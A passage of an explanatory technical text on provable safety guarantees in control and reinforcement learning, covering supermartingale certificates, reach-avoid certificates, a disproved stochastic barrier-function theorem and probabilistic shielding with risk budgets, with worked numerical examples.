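Smith and colleagues state that ε refers to the states they sampled, not to the states the drone visits during a race. The dynamics are also deterministic, so only the starting state is random. The local check could handle random transitions, and ε would then bound the average failure probability over starting states and noise, but the drift measurement would also have to include the noise.

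When neither check accepts the state, a planner steers the drone back toward the accepted region. In 500 simulated races, the combined system had a higher success rate than the learned policy alone, the planner alone and several controllers with other safety methods. The system isn't yet fast enough for this task, because the full computation took 125.6 milliseconds per step on average and the drone needs a new command every 100 milliseconds.

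### A function that falls on average

Sampling leaves the states between the samples unchecked. A certificate is a function that gives a bound for every starting state, provided that its conditions hold everywhere. For random transitions, we can use a function V that

- is never negative,
- is at least 1 in every state that violates the constraint, and
- satisfies E[V(s')] ≤ V(s) in every other state.

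The values of V along a run then form a supermartingale, a random sequence that never rises on average, so the violation probability φ(s) is at most V(s). If we stop each run at its first violation or after T steps, whichever comes first, the average of V at the stopping point is at most V(s). That average is also at least the fraction of runs that ended in a violation, because V is at least 1 at a violation and never negative elsewhere. The bound holds for every T, so it holds for all time.

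More generally, the probability that V ever reaches λ is at most V(s)/λ. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 euro, can't borrow and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 10% chance of ever holding 10 euros.

In the three-state example, A leads to B or C with equal chance, B is safe forever, and C leads to a violation with probability 3/4. Let V be 0.5 at A, 0.8 at C, 1 at the violation and 0.1 in the states that are safe forever. The average of V after one step is 0.45 from A and 0.775 from C, so V never rises on average. This proves that φ(A) ≤ 0.5. The true value is 0.375, so a certificate can be inaccurate and still valid.

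A learned estimate of φ may not be a certificate. If a network gives C the value 0.7, the average value after C exceeds 0.7, and the proof fails. Small errors also add up over time. If V can rise by up to c per step on average, the bound for T steps becomes V(s) + cT, so an error of 0.0001 per step adds 10 percentage points to the bound over 1,000 steps.

### Reaching a target with a certificate

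Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (2023), extend this idea to reaching a target. Their certificate guarantees that the system reaches the target without a violation with probability at least p. It has four conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
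4. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), V falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step on average.

For p = 0.9, V has to rise from at most 1 to at least 10 before a violation can happen, so the chance of a violation is at most 10%. Since V starts at 1 or less, can't go below zero, and falls by at least ε per step on average, a run takes at most 1/ε steps on average to reach either the target or the level 1/(1 − p). The certificate doesn't cover what happens after a run reaches the target.

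Žikelić and colleagues train the policy and V together as neural networks. A verifier then checks the conditions, and any state where one fails becomes training data for the next attempt. The verifier can't check every state, so it checks points on a grid and requires a larger decrease at each one. The extra decrease is the grid spacing times a constant that limits how quickly V and its average after one step can change between points.

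The grid brings back the curse of dimensionality. If this constant is 30 and the networks' decrease is 0.03 larger than required, the spacing has to be 0.001. A grid that fine has about a million points for two variables that each range from 0 to 1, and more than 10^12 for four.

The table gives the highest probability the verifier confirmed. The comparison method trains a certificate for reaching the target alone and adds safety afterwards.

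| Task | Reaching first, safety afterwards | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

The method works better when it can change the policy. When Žikelić and colleagues trained policies briefly and then searched for a certificate without changing them, the search failed on all three tasks. When they trained both the policy and certificate networks, they confirmed 96.7% on the two-variable system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but the search still failed on the pendulum. A failed search doesn't show that a policy is unsafe, because training may have missed a certificate that exists.

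A verified certificate rules out approximation error, since the verifier checks the trained networks themselves. But verification requires a formula for the dynamics and the exact distribution of the noise. If either is wrong, the proof applies to a different system from the real one.

### An almost-sure guarantee that failed

A certificate also depends on the theorem behind it being correct. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) offers a much stronger guarantee for systems in continuous time. Let b(s) be a function that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Under the paper's theorem, the system stays safe forever with probability 1 if the average rate of change of b is always at least −b.

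Without noise, this condition works. If b never shrinks faster than at rate b, it stays at or above b(0)e^(−t), which never reaches zero. But *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that the condition fails with noise. The counterexample is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, on a line where the safe set is x ≥ 0. With b(x) = x, the average rate of change of b is 0, which is at least −x everywhere in the safe set, so the condition holds.

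The theorem therefore implies that the walk never becomes negative. But a walk that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of crossing zero by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100. It eventually crosses with probability 1, the opposite of what the theorem states. The condition restricts only the average change, so individual runs can become negative even when the average stays positive.

The error in the proof is subtler. The proof divides time into intervals according to when b passes above or below a chosen level, and shows by induction that a bound holds on each interval. This covers all time only if the intervals together extend to infinity. But Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often immediately after reaching it, so all the later intervals have length zero and the induction never gets past that moment. Five later works cited by So and colleagues used the incorrect guarantee.

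A related certificate does provably work. It uses a function that grows to infinity at the boundary, and limits how fast this function can rise on average. In terms of b, with noise of size σ, the control has to push b away from zero at a rate of at least about σ²/b near the boundary. For σ = 1, that rate is about 100 at b = 0.01 and 10,000 at b = 0.0001. A motor with limited force can't meet this requirement unless the noise fades near the boundary.

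A push that grows without limit near the boundary may not be enough to keep the system from reaching it. If σ = 1 and the push is 1/√b, the system reaches the boundary with positive probability. The push has to grow faster, for example as 1/b.

### Shielding an agent while it learns

All of these methods check a finished policy. A shield restricts the agent's actions from the start, so it can also protect the agent during training. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee a violation probability of at most p for every policy that acts through their shield.

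The method assumes finitely many states and known transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, but it doesn't need the reward. It first computes β(s), a close upper bound on the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from s. Ordinary repeated backups starting from zero approach this probability from below, so stopping early would give a value that is too low. The shield therefore uses interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound.

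The shield then gives the agent a risk budget q, which starts at p. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a new budget for every possible next state. The new budgets must average at most q, and the budget for each next state s' must be at least β(s').

Suppose the budget is 5% and an action leads to a safe corridor with probability 0.9 and to a narrow ledge with probability 0.1. If β is 0 in the corridor and 0.2 on the ledge, the action needs a budget of at least 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so the shield allows it. The agent may assign all its budget to the ledge, which then gets 5% / 0.1 = 50%. If β on the ledge were 0.6, the action would need 6%, which is over the budget, so the agent could take it only some of the time, mixed with a safer action.

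The proof works like the one for supermartingales. The budget never rises on average, and it is 1 in every violating state because β is 1 there. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the starting budget, p. Small risks can't add up to more than p, since they all come out of the same budget.

The guarantee covers training because it holds for any policy, including an untrained one. It limits the probability of a violation in each episode, so violations can still happen. In the paper's Pac-Man task, p is 1% and training lasts 500,000 steps in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. If every episode ran to full length, the guarantee would allow up to five violations on average during training. If the agent first has to learn the transition probabilities, more violations can occur before the shield is ready.

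Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with limits between 0.1% and 5%, and report that it kept the agent within the limit throughout training in every environment. One of these, Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states even after they left out the coins, which don't affect safety. The shield slowed learning most in a task where the quickest route was too dangerous and the agent had to find another.

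The guarantee depends on the transition probabilities being accurate. Suppose the model gives a violation risk of 1 in 100,000 per step, but the real risk is 1 in 10,000. Over 600 steps, the violation probability is then 5.8% instead of 0.6%, so it exceeds a limit of 1%.

### Shields without a known model

Several papers from 2026 relax this assumption. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to estimate a set of possible transition probabilities, and builds the shield from that set. If the true probabilities are in the set, which holds with high confidence, every policy the shield allows is safe. With more samples, the set shrinks and the agent can earn more reward.

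In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the transition probabilities while the agent explores. They assume that the designer already knows which transitions are possible. The agent has to balance safety against gathering data, and the designer has to decide when to recompute the shield.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns a model of unknown dynamics with uncertainty estimates. A backup policy, computed in advance, takes over when necessary. Under regularity assumptions on the dynamics, the paper proves a lower bound on the probability of staying safe at all times.

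Other shields replace the model with a learned critic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. They report that in simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that looks only one step ahead, and task performance was similar.

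Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, give a bound for a shield with a learned critic. The budget here limits the expected discounted cost instead of the violation probability, so it has the weaknesses of any limit on expected cost. If the agent starts with budget x₀, the expected cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The bound applies during training too, but it is weak while the critic is inaccurate. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the permitted cost, which is twice the limit of 10 used in four of the paper's six tasks. To keep the addition below 1, the critic has to be accurate to within 0.005 everywhere. Test runs can't confirm this, because they only reach some of the states.

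In experiments with three training runs per task, PROSH mostly stayed within the limit, with occasional small violations. On the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal between hazards, only one other method was safer, and it earned almost no reward. The safety bound holds with random transitions, but the proof that the shield preserves the best achievable reward requires deterministic ones. With random transitions, the agent must also divide its budget among the possible next states. PROSH does this by a fixed rule, and the paper suggests learning the division instead.
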